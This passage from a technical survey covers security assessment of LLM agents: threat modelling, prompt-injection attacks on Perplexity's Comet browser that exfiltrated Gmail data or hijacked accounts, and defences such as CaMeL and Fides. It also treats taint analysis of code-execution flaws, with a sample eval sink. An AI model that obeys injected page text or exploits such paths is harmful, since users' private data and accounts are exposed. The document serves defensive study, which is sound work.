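A threat model produces hypotheses that can be tested. For example, to test whether an email can trigger an improper search in the office assistant, a tester could put an email containing a harmless instruction in a dummy mailbox, ask the assistant an ordinary question, and check the database log for searches that the question did not require. The log is better evidence than the assistant's answer, because the answer may omit some of the model's actions.

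Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes a rare published case in which a threat model guided security tests. Perplexity hired the firm to test the AI browsing features of its Comet browser before launch. An assistant in Comet's sidebar can read the current page and the browsing history and can operate the browser much as a person would.

The auditors divided the system into two main trust zones. One was the user's computer, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and the other was Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching its history created data paths between the zones. From this, the auditors hypothesized that an attacker could use the tools to extract private data from sites where the user was logged in, or to act as the user.

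They then built five working attacks in which the assistant sent a user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server when the user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled. The attacks used four kinds of prompt injection, and each presented the page's text as having an authority that a web page doesn't have. One attack stopped working after a trivial change in wording, so a single failed attempt is poor evidence that a path is safe.

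The auditors used the threat model to identify which data to target and which tools could move it. They could not predict from it whether the assistant would obey injected instructions, and they devised the attacks from their knowledge of prompt injection.

Trail of Bits made five recommendations:

- Start threat modeling at the beginning of development, and include the risks specific to AI.
- Treat system instructions, user input and outside content as separate levels of trust, with different validation rules.
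- Test regularly with a library of prompt injections.
- Give the agent only the permissions it needs, and check what it can actually access.
- Validate and monitor input to the AI like any other untrusted input.

The second is the hardest to follow, because the host code can track where each piece of text came from but can't make the model treat text differently according to its source. Minimal permissions apply regardless of what the model outputs.

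A second team later reached Gmail through Comet. *Agentic Browser Security* describes a flaw in Comet that Chaikin and Sahib found while working at Brave, which makes a competing browser. Comet passed part of a web page to its model without distinguishing the page's content from the user's request. In their demonstration, a comment on a Reddit page let an attacker take over the user's Perplexity account after the user asked Comet to summarize the page. Browsers normally prevent one site from reading another's data, but the assistant acted with the user's access to every site.

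Brave's proposed defenses focus more on the steps after the model call. Chaikin and Sahib recommend separating the user's request from page content, but add that the model's output may still be unsafe. They also recommend that the browser check each proposed action against the user's request, ask the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email, and keep agent mode separate from ordinary browsing.

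The two accounts give these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Trail of Bits audits Comet, before launch. |
| July 25 | Brave finds its flaw and reports it to Perplexity. |
| July 27 | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and makes a first fix. |
| July 28 | Brave finds the fix incomplete. |
| August 13 | The flaw appears fixed in Brave's final test. |
| August 20 | Brave publishes its findings. |
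| Later | Brave finds that Perplexity still has not fully prevented this kind of attack, and reports it again. |

Together, the two accounts show that the audit came before both the launch and Brave's discovery. Neither dates the launch, so it is unclear whether it came before July 25. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit had helped to close the gaps it found before launch. That may be true even though Brave's attack worked. Perplexity could have stopped the five original attacks without stopping a differently worded one, or a later change could have created a new vulnerability. The accounts don't show which of these happened, or that the auditors missed Brave's flaw.

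A web page could still cause an assistant to access a user's mailbox about three months after auditors had demonstrated that danger. An assessor should therefore keep such a threat open after the known attacks have stopped working, until a control outside the language model blocks the path.

### Who draws the diagram, and when

The results also depend on what the analyst knows about the system and how they diagram it. Some threats in the payments study exist only if the buyer's and the seller's agents share a tool server, so an analyst who drew two separate servers would have no reason to list those threats. In the banking study, documentation raised ThreMoLIA's coverage from 46 flaws to 54 in one configuration, even though the application was unchanged. For the office assistant, it would be sensible to draw the flows from the actual permissions, compare them with the developer's diagram,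 and ask about any differences.

A correct diagram goes out of date when the system changes. If the company gives the assistant a fourth tool, for sending email, the number of possible flows between tools rises from nine to sixteen. One of the new flows runs from the customer database to an outside address, so data could leave the company before any employee reads the answer.

Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) advises teams to keep at least a threat model's trust zones, attackers and connections between zones up to date. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* says that a threat model kept as a document is out of date as soon as it is written, and describes a tool that automatically repeats the analysis when the code changes. Repeating the analysis helps when a company adds a tool to its own code, but helps less when an outside server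 changes its tools after approval.

Prompt changes are also a reason to reopen the threat model. The $80 camera scenario depends on an earlier release that changed only the prompt of the component that checked the user's spending limit. A team that reopened its threat model only for code changes would not have done so for that release.

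## Architecture review

In an architecture review, the reviewer looks for protections that, unlike the shopper's spending limit, do not depend on a model following its prompt. The reviewer mainly asks which security properties would still hold if an attacker chose the model's output. This is the threat modeler's exercise of replacing the model with an attacker, used here to separate security claims that the design enforces from those that are only predictions about the model.

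For one possible version of the office assistant, the result might look like this:

| Claim | What supports it | If an attacker controlled the output |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant never changes a customer record. | The database account has only read rights. | Holds |
| Generated scripts cannot contact outside servers. | The code runner has no network connection. | Holds |
| Employees see only the records that their own accounts would show. | The prompt states the rule, but all employees share one database account. | Fails |
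| Customer data stays inside the company. | The assistant has no tool for sending email. | Fails if the chat window loads content from outside addresses |

### The reviewer's checks

The first check is for least privilege. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* recommends giving a model as few capabilities as possible at a time, and changing them when its input changes. The office assistant could start with all three tools and lose the code runner once mail enters the prompt. The host code, not the prompt, has to remove the tool. The same principle applies to tool arguments. For example, the model doesn't need to supply the employee's user ID, because the host code already has it.

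The protection gained by revoking an agent's tools depends on when the monitor revokes them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a "fence theorem" about this in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, an injection can't reveal anything to an attacker that the agent's normal task couldn't also reveal. Revoking the tools later, even before the agent reads a secret, is too late because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session.

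The theorem covers attackers who see the content and order of messages but not their timing. It also assumes that each injection causes a single call, and that the agent follows a plan fixed before it reads anything untrusted. The office assistant chooses each step as it goes, so it would need a redesign before the theorem applied to it. Removing tools also makes an agent less useful, since one that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply to that message.

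Next, the reviewer checks whether any model with powerful tools also receives untrusted input, either directly or through another model. For example, if one model summarizes a stranger's email and a second model reads the summary, the email can influence both. NCC Group therefore advises that models that can take sensitive actions never receive output from models that read untrusted text.

Every action should also pass through one enforced check. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) relates this to the reference monitor, a long-established idea in computer security. It has to check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for someone to verify. The Codex sandbox would fail the first requirement if a company relied on it for tools from MCP servers. The reviewer lists everything the application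 can do to the outside world and traces each item back to the check.

Generated code, the largest category in LiLCVE, needs its own isolation. The reviewer assumes an attacker wrote the code and examines which files, credentials and network connections it can use. The reviewer also checks what leaves the sandbox. Dongol distinguishes sandboxes that discard a program's changes from those that let the changes persist. In the second kind, injected code can leak data without making a call, by altering a variable that the agent later sends. The office assistant's code runner could be limited to receiving the amounts to add and returning a number, which might be wrong but couldn't carry an instruction.

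The reviewer then asks whose authority each tool call uses. Some developers give the tools broad rights and check the user's permissions after the model requests a call, but NCC Group warns that developers can easily forget one of these checks. It recommends that the host code attach the user's own session token to the call, without showing the token to the model. The database would then refuse any record that the employee may not see, even if the developer forgot a check. However, a stranger could still use an email to misuse the rights that the employee does have. The attacks on Comet misused a user's rights in this way.

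Human approval can help when a design can't separate untrusted text from sensitive actions, but its value depends on exactly what the user approves. Dongol compares two agents that need approval to send a message. In the first, approval permits the next message, whatever it contains. An injected instruction can make the agent send private data under that approval, and the reply the user approved never goes out. In the second, approval covers only the exact message, so the monitor rejects any other. In an example from Brauchler's talk, a user approves what looks like a friend request while the model calls a tool that transfers money. The host code should therefore build the approval screen from the pending call, not from the model's description of it.

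### What reviewers say they find

NCC Group says it has tested dozens of AI applications and regularly finds that developers used a conventional design and added guardrails, which filter malicious text, when they needed to separate trusted from untrusted data. In many applications, a single model can call every function in every situation. Attackers most often gain extra rights through indirect prompt injection and through models that have more authority than their users.

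Brauchler gives three examples of the consequences. One application let his team run code that reached an internal cloud environment. Another exposed administrator passwords through its document search, and a third let the team take control of administrators' sessions.

The findings are serious, but NCC Group sells such reviews and advertises them at the end of its article. The company doesn't say how many applications had each problem, and its customers may not be typical. The findings do fit the pattern in LiLCVE.

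### Gatekeepers and orchestration trees

*Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, also by Brauchler, describes designs that keep untrusted text away from powerful tools. The simplest is the gatekeeper pattern. A user-facing model receives the user's request and can call sensitive functions, but never receives outside content. When the task requires such content, this model requests a summary from the host code. The host code passes the content to a data-facing model, which has no sensitive functions and ideally no functions at all. The host code then shows the summary to the user, but puts only a placeholder in the user-facing model's history. Both roles can use the same underlying model, because the separation comes from their different prompts and tools.

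If the outside content is a set of product reviews, a malicious review can cause a misleading summary but can't trigger a purchase. The design fails if attacker-controlled text reaches the user-facing model by another route, so the architecture reviewer has to trace every input to that model.

The orchestration tree extends this idea to applications with many functions. A root model reads the user's request and a list of recent tasks, then passes the job to a "leaf" model with a single purpose, such as reading weather data or changing account details. The root never receives the leaves' output. Intermediate "branch" models can read extra data to help choose a leaf, but they can't pass data back to the root, which limits the damage if a branch reads something malicious.

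Neither pattern fits the office assistant perfectly, because the names in the mail determine what it looks up in the database, so some information has to cross from the untrusted side to the trusted side. Brauchler proposes converting that information to a safe type, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. The mail-reading model could return only customer numbers. Ordinary code, not a second model, must then check that each number exists and belongs to the sender of an email from this week, after which the host code would run a fixed query. A malicious email could still add names to the list of complaints or remove them, but it couldn't write a query or request the records of a customer who hadn't written in.

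Brauchler says that these patterns have worked in real deployments, but he gives no measurements. Researchers have measured two stricter designs, CaMeL and Fides.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan in advance

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the CaMeL architecture in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Before the system reads any untrusted data, a planning model turns the user's request into a short program. A custom interpreter then runs the program. When a step involves understanding untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks these tags against a policy before every tool call.

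For the office assistant, the program might fetch this week's mail, extract the names of customers who complained, look up their spending and display the result. An email could corrupt the list of names, but it couldn't add a step that sends the list to somebody else. The policy also restricts the planned steps. For example, it could prevent the program from sending customer data to an address found in an email.

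The main results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks covered by its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

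### Fides: tracking labels during the run

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft design that lets the agent choose its next step during the run. Every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and combining trusted with untrusted data gives untrusted data. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

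The program around the model checks the labels before each tool call. One basic policy allows an important action only if the decision to take it and all its arguments are trusted. Another lets the agent send data only to people on the data's list of readers. Developers can adjust these rules for each tool, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in its body.

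If every email went straight into the prompt, all later decisions would become untrusted, a form of what researchers call label creep. Fides avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planning model only their names. Costa and colleagues illustrate the method with a user who asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one:

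1. The agent fetches the emails, and Fides stores the untrusted text in a variable.
2. A quarantined model reads the variable and answers whether it contains a meeting request. The program restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planning model sees this answer. If it is yes, the planning model asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants.
4. Fides stores these details in another variable, and the planning model passes the variable's name to the calendar tool.
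5. Before the call, Fides replaces the name with the stored details and checks the labels.

The yes-or-no answer still comes from untrusted text, so a strict policy would block the calendar event. A developer can make an exception for such answers because a single bit can't contain a new instruction, although a malicious email could still cause a false yes.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against Fides. With the checks, none succeeded against either. Hiding data in variables, as Fides does, therefore reduced the number of successful attacks, but the policy checks were needed to stop the rest.

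The checks also prevented many legitimate tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

The paper's headline result is that Fides completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent with the same policy checks. However, its completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. Part of this gap arose because GPT-4o used the variables badly. With the o1 reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures were unavoidable under the policy. For instance, many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is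 meant to prevent when the file is untrusted.

### Later evaluations

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Microsoft, argues that this comparison is unfair to Fides because real agents without such protection usually ask a person before taking important actions. The researchers therefore measured the share of AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without asking. With o3-mini, a basic agent that needed approval for every important action finished 24.3%. Fides finished 50.1%, because it needed approval only when a call failed the policy check.

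The study's own agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. It builds on Fides but gives the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can avoid steps that would need approval. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten tasks, this replaces ten questions with one, but a user who vouches for the email without reading it carefully removes the protection from all ten actions. The study didn't test this risk because it assumed people would give the right answer.

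The results were much worse on tasks that an agent can't plan in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all do, with 560 attack cases. The tasks also include legitimate instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying.

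CaMeL completed none of the tasks with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.5 or Llama 3.3 70B. No attacks succeeded either, but this is weak evidence of its security, because an agent that does nothing would get the same score. Without a defense, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks when there was no attack, and 38% of the attacks on it succeeded. Li and colleagues did not test Fides.

The zeros may exaggerate CaMeL's weakness. *AutoDojo* (2026) leaves CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each environment. Li and colleagues also told every agent to finish without asking for confirmation, so no human could help with blocked steps. Still, they attribute the result mainly to CaMeL's fixed plan, and a better model wouldn't remove that limit, because it can't plan for information that the design prevents it from seeing. An assessor needs to know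 how many of the application's real tasks have steps that someone could write down in advance. Someone could do this for the office assistant's question about complaints, but not for a request to "deal with this week's mail", where the steps depend on what the mail says.

These benchmarks also use attacks that don't adapt to the defense. Narisetty and colleagues warn that adaptive attackers have defeated many defenses that looked strong on fixed tests, although those defenses relied on the model or on filters. They tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules, with the small Qwen2.5-7B model. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind did no better, at 2.6%. This result is encouraging but covers only one system and one type of adaptive attack.

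### Proofs about the fixed part

An assessor can go further than testing and prove some properties of the program around the language model. In model checking, a tool explores every state that a finite description of the program can reach. In theorem proving, a person or tool constructs a mathematical proof, and software checks each step.

Suppose the company adds an email-sending tool to the office assistant. The rule is that once untrusted text has entered the prompt, the assistant can send a message only if the employee has approved that exact message. A simple description of the system records whether untrusted text is present and whether the approval exists, which gives four states. The model may request any of the four tools in each state, so the checker examines 16 combinations. If the host code in the description blocks the email in every forbidden case, the rule holds for any model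 output.

Dantas and colleagues describe several tools that work on such descriptions. AgentProof extracts a graph of an agent's steps from code written in any of four common frameworks and checks it against rules. It handles graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. Missing approval steps may therefore be common, but Dantas and colleagues give the evidence about AgentProof their lowest rating because it comes from one small study. Another tool, VeriGuard, proves properties of a policy before deployment and then uses the policy to monitor the agent.

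All of these proofs require a finite workflow specified in advance. If the model adds steps during the run, the checker has no complete graph to examine. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, whereas long programming tasks can involve hundreds. For an open-ended agent, verifying the code that permits or blocks each action is more realistic than verifying the whole plan.

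Reviewers should also check what a proof assumes about the model. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof language Lean to check workflows at two levels before they run. The structural checks detect problems such as a step that reads an unset variable, and they don't depend on the model. The semantic checks assume that each model step can produce the intended result if its input meets the stated conditions. They help find gaps in a workflow, and workflows that passed performed better on programming and reading tasks. But they can't support a security claim about a hostile model, because they assume the good behavior that an attacker would try to prevent.

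### What the guarantees rest on

A guarantee from CaMeL, Fides or a model checker applies to a description of the system. It applies to the real application only if three assumptions are true.

The first is complete mediation, which means that every action passes through the check. A forgotten administrative function or a tool with its own network connection may bypass it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, describe a system that compares each proposed action with facts held on a server. Their guarantee excludes actions that bypass the server, malicious code inside an approved tool, and a compromised source of facts. They also require the server to recheck the facts after a person approves an action, since the situation may have changed.

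The labels must also be correct. In the Fides experiments, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it ruled out attacks through fields they had wrongly trusted. A company has no list of the attacks it will face. In the office assistant, a developer might trust the whole customer database because it belongs to the company, and overlook the fields that customers fill in themselves. Narisetty and colleagues add that users can paste untrusted text into their own requests, and that the deployed form of Fides treats data with a missing label as trusted.

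Finally, the policy must express what the company wants. Using a language model to translate requirements into formal rules is risky. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o described planning problems in a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models may do better, but a checker can only confirm that the system follows a rule, not that the rule has the right meaning, so someone who understands the requirement has to read the formal version.

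Even with correct labels and policies, a system may leak confidential information. Fides controls the data the agent copies into a tool call, but not everything an observer can infer from the agent's actions. If the agent sends a message only when a customer's debt exceeds a certain amount, anyone who sees that message learns something about the debt. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would prevent the agent from taking almost any visible action after reading confidential data.

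### Harm that obeys the policy

Some harmful results break no rule. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. One of the emails causes the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The planning model never receives the email, the recipient comes from the user's request, and the policy allows untrusted text in the message, so Fides sends the empty summary. In the office assistant, a similar email could cause the mail-reading model to leave out other customers' complaints, and the employee would see a short but plausible list.

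A stricter policy could require the summary itself to be trusted. This would block the attack, but it would also block every accurate summary of an untrusted email. Costa and colleagues' count of successful attacks doesn't fully reflect the harm from attacks like this one, because their corrected AgentDojo scores exclude actions that the policy allowed and attacks that only changed text.

In Dongol's example, a user allows an agent to send her confidential calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker gets the agent to send the calendar with an email that doesn't request a meeting. The agent has gone beyond what the user authorized, but it passes Dongol's security test because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar by requesting a meeting.

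Payments show the problem most clearly. *PlanGuard* (2026) presents a defense that compares an agent's actions with a plan based only on the user's request. If the user writes "Pay the bill in the email", the defense can confirm that the user wanted a payment, but it can't verify whether the amount and account number are right, because both come from the email. Checking them requires information that the sender of the email can't change, such as the supplier's account number and the original order in the company's records.

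## Static analysis of the application's code

An architectural guarantee covers only the routes that somebody has found, and a large code base can contain many. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, by Liu, Deng and colleagues, examined a version of LangChain, a popular framework for building language-model applications, that had more than 1,600 Python files. Static analysis tools search such code automatically, without running it, and usually use taint analysis to find paths from sources to sinks.

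### Taint analysis step by step

Suppose the office assistant's host code has one function that fetches mail, one that builds the prompt, one that calls the model and one that runs scripts. A taint analysis takes five steps:

1. The analyst marks the sources and sinks, or uses lists that come with the tool. The mail function is a source. Python's exec, which runs a piece of text as code, is a sink.
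2. Within each function, the tool links every place where a variable gets a value to every place where the program later uses that value. If the program builds a prompt from an email, the prompt is tainted too.
3. The tool extends these links between functions with a call graph, a map of which functions call which. It works forward from the sources and backward from the sinks.
4. A function that appears in both searches may lie on a complete path. The tool checks whether an unbroken chain of links leads through it from a source to a sink.
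5. The tool looks for a sanitizer, which is code that rejects dangerous values or makes them harmless. It drops the paths that have an adequate one.

This procedure fails at two steps when applied to the office assistant. Step 2 requires a link from the prompt to the model's output, but no code describes how the model turns one into the other. Step 3 requires knowing which function runs next, but that depends on the model's answer.

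### When the model's answer selects the function

Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, describe a flaw they found in a popular open-source agent, whose developers have since fixed it. In outline, the code looks like this:

```python
tools = {"search": Search(), "web": WebSearch(),
         "checked_search": CheckedSearch()}

def assistant(prompt):
    answer = call_model(prompt)
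    tool = tools[answer["tool"]]
    return tool.run(answer["content"])

class CheckedSearch:
    def run(self, content):
        # under one condition, part of the content runs as code
        return eval(part_of(content))
```

The user's text enters at the top, and eval, which treats text as Python code, is at the bottom. The function "assistant" calls CheckedSearch indirectly, through tool.run, where the value of "tool" depends on a word in the model's answer. A call graph that contains only direct calls doesn't connect "assistant" to CheckedSearch, so the analyzer finds no path and reports nothing.

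A more cautious tool could connect tool.run to every method called "run" in the program. It would find this flaw, but it would also find paths through unrelated classes that have a method of that name. Python makes this worse because developers don't have to declare the types of variables.

If the tool list is fixed, the analyst can add the missing connections by hand. This example needs three, and none of them is a false path, because an attacker who controls the model's output can choose any tool on the list. The office assistant would also need three. This method stops working once the company connects an outside tool server, because the list is then no longer in the code.

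LLMSmith, which Liu, Deng and their team presented in October 2024, was an early tool for finding such chains. It starts at a sink such as exec and searches the code base for files that mention the sink. It builds a call graph for those files only, finds the function that calls the sink, and repeats the search with that function until it reaches one that application developers call directly. Extra rules cover some of the implicit calls that arise when one class inherits a method from another.

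Restricting the search to relevant files let LLMSmith find many more chains in far less time. On its own, PyCG, the general call-graph tool inside LLMSmith, found 13 chains across the 11 frameworks tested and produced no result for LangChain after 24 hours. LLMSmith found 51 chains in about 20 seconds and handled six of the eight implicit calls in them.

LLMSmith does no automatic data-flow analysis, so it avoids the problem of the model call. A chain shows that one function can lead to another, and Liu and colleagues checked by hand whether an attacker could exploit it. They could run arbitrary code through 44 of the 51 chains. The other seven were false positives, a rate of 13.7%. In some of these, an attacker couldn't control what reached the sink. In another, Auto-GPT ran the generated code in a container isolated from the host. They found 20 vulnerabilities, 13 of which received CVE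 numbers.

These results come from frameworks with functions built solely to run model-written code. In those frameworks, a call chain from a public function to exec gives an assessor most of the evidence they need. Complete applications are harder to analyze. On 20 applications, Liu and colleagues' tool had 33 times the precision of LLMSmith. They attribute LLMSmith's low precision to its coarse call graph and the many indirect calls in Python.

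### The missing summary

A model call can be written as a formula:

o = M(T[p1, ..., pn])

T is the prompt template, p1 to pn are the values the program puts into the template's placeholders, M is the model, and o is the output the program uses. In the office assistant's second round, p1 might be the employee's question and p2 the week's mail. The analysis requires information about whether each placeholder's content influences o. Without it, the only options are crude: pass all taint through the call or pass none.

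An analyzer that does not track untrusted data through the model call misses real flaws. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used static analyzers, treat the model's output as opaque and never mark it as a source. Either tool would trace an email into the office assistant's prompt but no further, so a clean report would not show whether the route from the email to the code runner is safe. Analysts can add their own rules to both tools, and the supplied rules change, so an assessor should check the installed version, for example by running it on a short program that passes a model's output straight to exec.

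Some tools cover only the first half of the route, up to the prompt. Psalm, an analyzer for PHP, has a *TaintedLlmPrompt* warning that treats the prompt as a sink and reports any user input that can reach it. In the office assistant, this would flag the employee's question, which is supposed to be in the prompt. The warning helps list where outside text enters, but it can't distinguish a chat window that prints the model's output as plain text from a program that runs it as a script.

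*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that treats the model's output as a taint source. The tool comes with a list of 97 functions that return model output, and it uses a language model to help recognize wrappers that developers have written around them. It then uses Pysa, an open-source analyzer for Python, to trace the output to any of 236 sinks. Finally, a language model reviews the paths and discards those whose prompt contains only fixed text and those whose sanitizer it judges adequate.

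He et al. tested TaintP2X on 35 known flaws. It found 27 (77.1%), compared with 17 for LLMSmith. Almost all of that lead comes from database, file and network flaws, which LLMSmith wasn't designed to find. On the 22 code-injection flaws, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith 17, so the totals make TaintP2X look much better at tracing code than it is.

They also ran it on 4,772 open-source projects with at least 50 stars on GitHub. Before the final review by a language model, the tool had 263 candidate paths, of which 95 were real, a precision of 36.1%. The complete tool kept 114 paths, of which 78 were real, a precision of 68.4%. The review removed most of the false alarms, but it also removed real paths. The paper counts only four of these, although the drop from 95 to 78 is 17.

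The published results total 101 paths in 75 projects, and 74 of the paths end by running code or a command. The researchers reported 40 issues to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five by the time of publication. An unconfirmed report may still be correct, since the maintainers may not have answered it.

The remaining false alarms occurred because the tool mistook some functions for model calls, flagged some sinks that an attacker couldn't exploit, and overlooked checks that happen only at run time. A tool could also miss a real vulnerability by treating an incomplete check as sufficient. In both of the paper's case studies, the program checked the model's output, but incompletely. He et al. add that the tool has difficulty with dynamic imports and code generated during the run. It can find the line where the office assistant runs a script, but it can't analyze the script because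 the model doesn't write it until run time.

### PRISM: labeling what happened to each placeholder

TaintP2X treats any prompt with changing content as a possible source of taint. PRISM, a method from Xu, Cheng and their team, tries to infer from an observed prompt and output whether each placeholder's content reaches the output.

The team began with a public collection of Python applications from GitHub. A program-analysis agent located the model calls, inferred plausible values for the placeholders from the surrounding code, and ran the prompts. This gave 8,119 pairs, each consisting of a placeholder and an output. The researchers then described the pairs along two dimensions. The first is how much of the placeholder's content survives:

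| What survives | Example in the office assistant |
|---|---|
| The exact words | A customer's name goes from an email into a database query. |
| The meaning | The answer describes a complaint in other words. |
| The main points | Forty emails become a three-sentence summary. |
| A decision, score or category | An email becomes "complaint" or "no complaint". |
| Nothing observable | A setting for the tone of letters has no effect on a query. |

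The second dimension is the form of the output, which may be ordinary language, structured data such as a table, or something executable such as code or a command. The researchers derived 15 labels from these dimensions and added ten more after reading 200 of the pairs, for a total of 25. A placeholder can have several labels, and 76.3% of placeholders do.

A placeholder counts as unreachable only if all its labels are among these four: the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability to use it, or refused the request. Otherwise its content may have reached the output, so it counts as reachable, even if the case is doubtful or the placeholder only determines a yes or no. The output is tainted if any reachable placeholder is tainted. For yes-or-no answers, this rule is stricter than Fides, which lets developers make an exception, and it is safer when the answer decides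 whether the program does something harmful.

Three language models from different companies assign the labels. They first work separately, then see one another's reasons for up to three rounds, and PRISM keeps each label that at least two of them support. Their agreement was substantial, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. By these labels, only 7% of the placeholders had no influence on the output, so an analysis that passes all taint through a model call is right about the call itself for 93% of placeholders.

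It does much worse at predicting vulnerabilities, because a tainted output often never reaches a sink. Xu and colleagues measured this on 353 placeholder-sink pairs from 62 files that contain dangerous sinks. For each pair, three reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled the placeholder could get content through the model to the sink. They judged this possible for 110 of the pairs.

Passing everything means reporting all 353 pairs, including all 110 real ones, so recall is 100% and precision is 110/353, or 31.2%. The F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), is 47.5%.

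| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Ask a model directly (four models) | 58.1–69.6% | 39.1–68.2% | 50.0–62.8% |
| PRISM (four models) | 69.7–73.5% | 88.2–93.6% | 78.6–81.7% |

In the second row, a language model received the code, the prompt and the output and judged the whole route from the placeholder to the sink at once. PRISM does this in two steps. It uses the labels to determine whether the placeholder reaches the output, then has a language model judge whether the output reaches the sink, using only the source code and the sink's location. The best version of PRISM found 103 of the 110 real pairs and raised 39 false alarms.

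The labels probably contribute little to this improvement. "Ignored" is by far the most common of the four labels that can make a placeholder unreachable, and it appears on only 30 of the 353 pairs, including four real ones. Passing everything except those 30 pairs would raise precision from 31.2% to only 32.8%. Most of the gain must therefore come from the second step, but the study doesn't report how well that step does alone. The result still gives an assessor who uses a language model to review code a reason to ask about the model call and the code after it separately.

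The labels are more useful for deciding what to examine first. When a placeholder influenced generated code, 85.2% of the pairs were real. When it influenced generated commands, seven of the eight pairs were real. None of the 11 pairs in which the model produced a general summary was real. But the 110 real pairs come from only 22 files, so a few unusual programs could change these rates considerably.

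Most of PRISM's missed flaws also came from the second step, where the language model failed to trace data through framework code, callbacks or several stages of processing. Others came from wrong labels, such as a system prompt labeled "Ignored" that had influenced the style of the output. In the false alarms, the language model reported that data could reach a sink, but the reviewers disagreed. The paper's error analysis counts 17 missed flaws and 17 false alarms. These counts match none of its published results, so the analysis is more useful for identifying the causes of errors than for counting them.

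Labels can also shorten a manual review slightly by showing which code feeds only placeholders that the model ignores. Across 295 files, labels removed an average of 1.1% of the lines that a reviewer would otherwise have to trace back from the model call. The paper's headline figure of 23% covers only the 14 files in which the method removed anything.

### Six real flaws in OpenClaw

The PRISM paper also tested the method on the six published OpenClaw vulnerabilities that could still be reproduced with two current models. PRISM correctly classified the code before and after each fix, 12 cases in all. Treating every case as vulnerable wrongly flagged the six fixed versions, and asking a model directly missed two flaws and raised one false alarm.

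Twelve cases are too few to establish much. A method that is right 90% of the time would get a perfect score on 12 independent cases more than a quarter of the time, and these cases are not independent, because they are six pairs of closely related programs.

The reasons for PRISM's correct classifications matter more to an assessor than its score. CVE-2026-22175 let a command in an attacker's message bypass OpenClaw's list of approved commands. PRISM classified the old version as vulnerable because the model turned the message into a tool call, and the fixed version as safe because the model refused. In the other five fixed versions, the model ignored the injected text.

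The labels "Ignored" and "Policy Refusal" record how a particular model responded to a particular message. Another model might comply, or the same model might if the message were reworded. The PRISM paper describes its method as sound relative to its labels, meaning that it misses no flow as long as the labels are right, but these two labels can be right for the recorded message and wrong for the next one. A path that PRISM reports therefore gives the assessor a specific lead, but if PRISM clears a path, the assessor still needs to find out whether any code would have stopped the flow had the model complied.

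### Sightline: measuring attention

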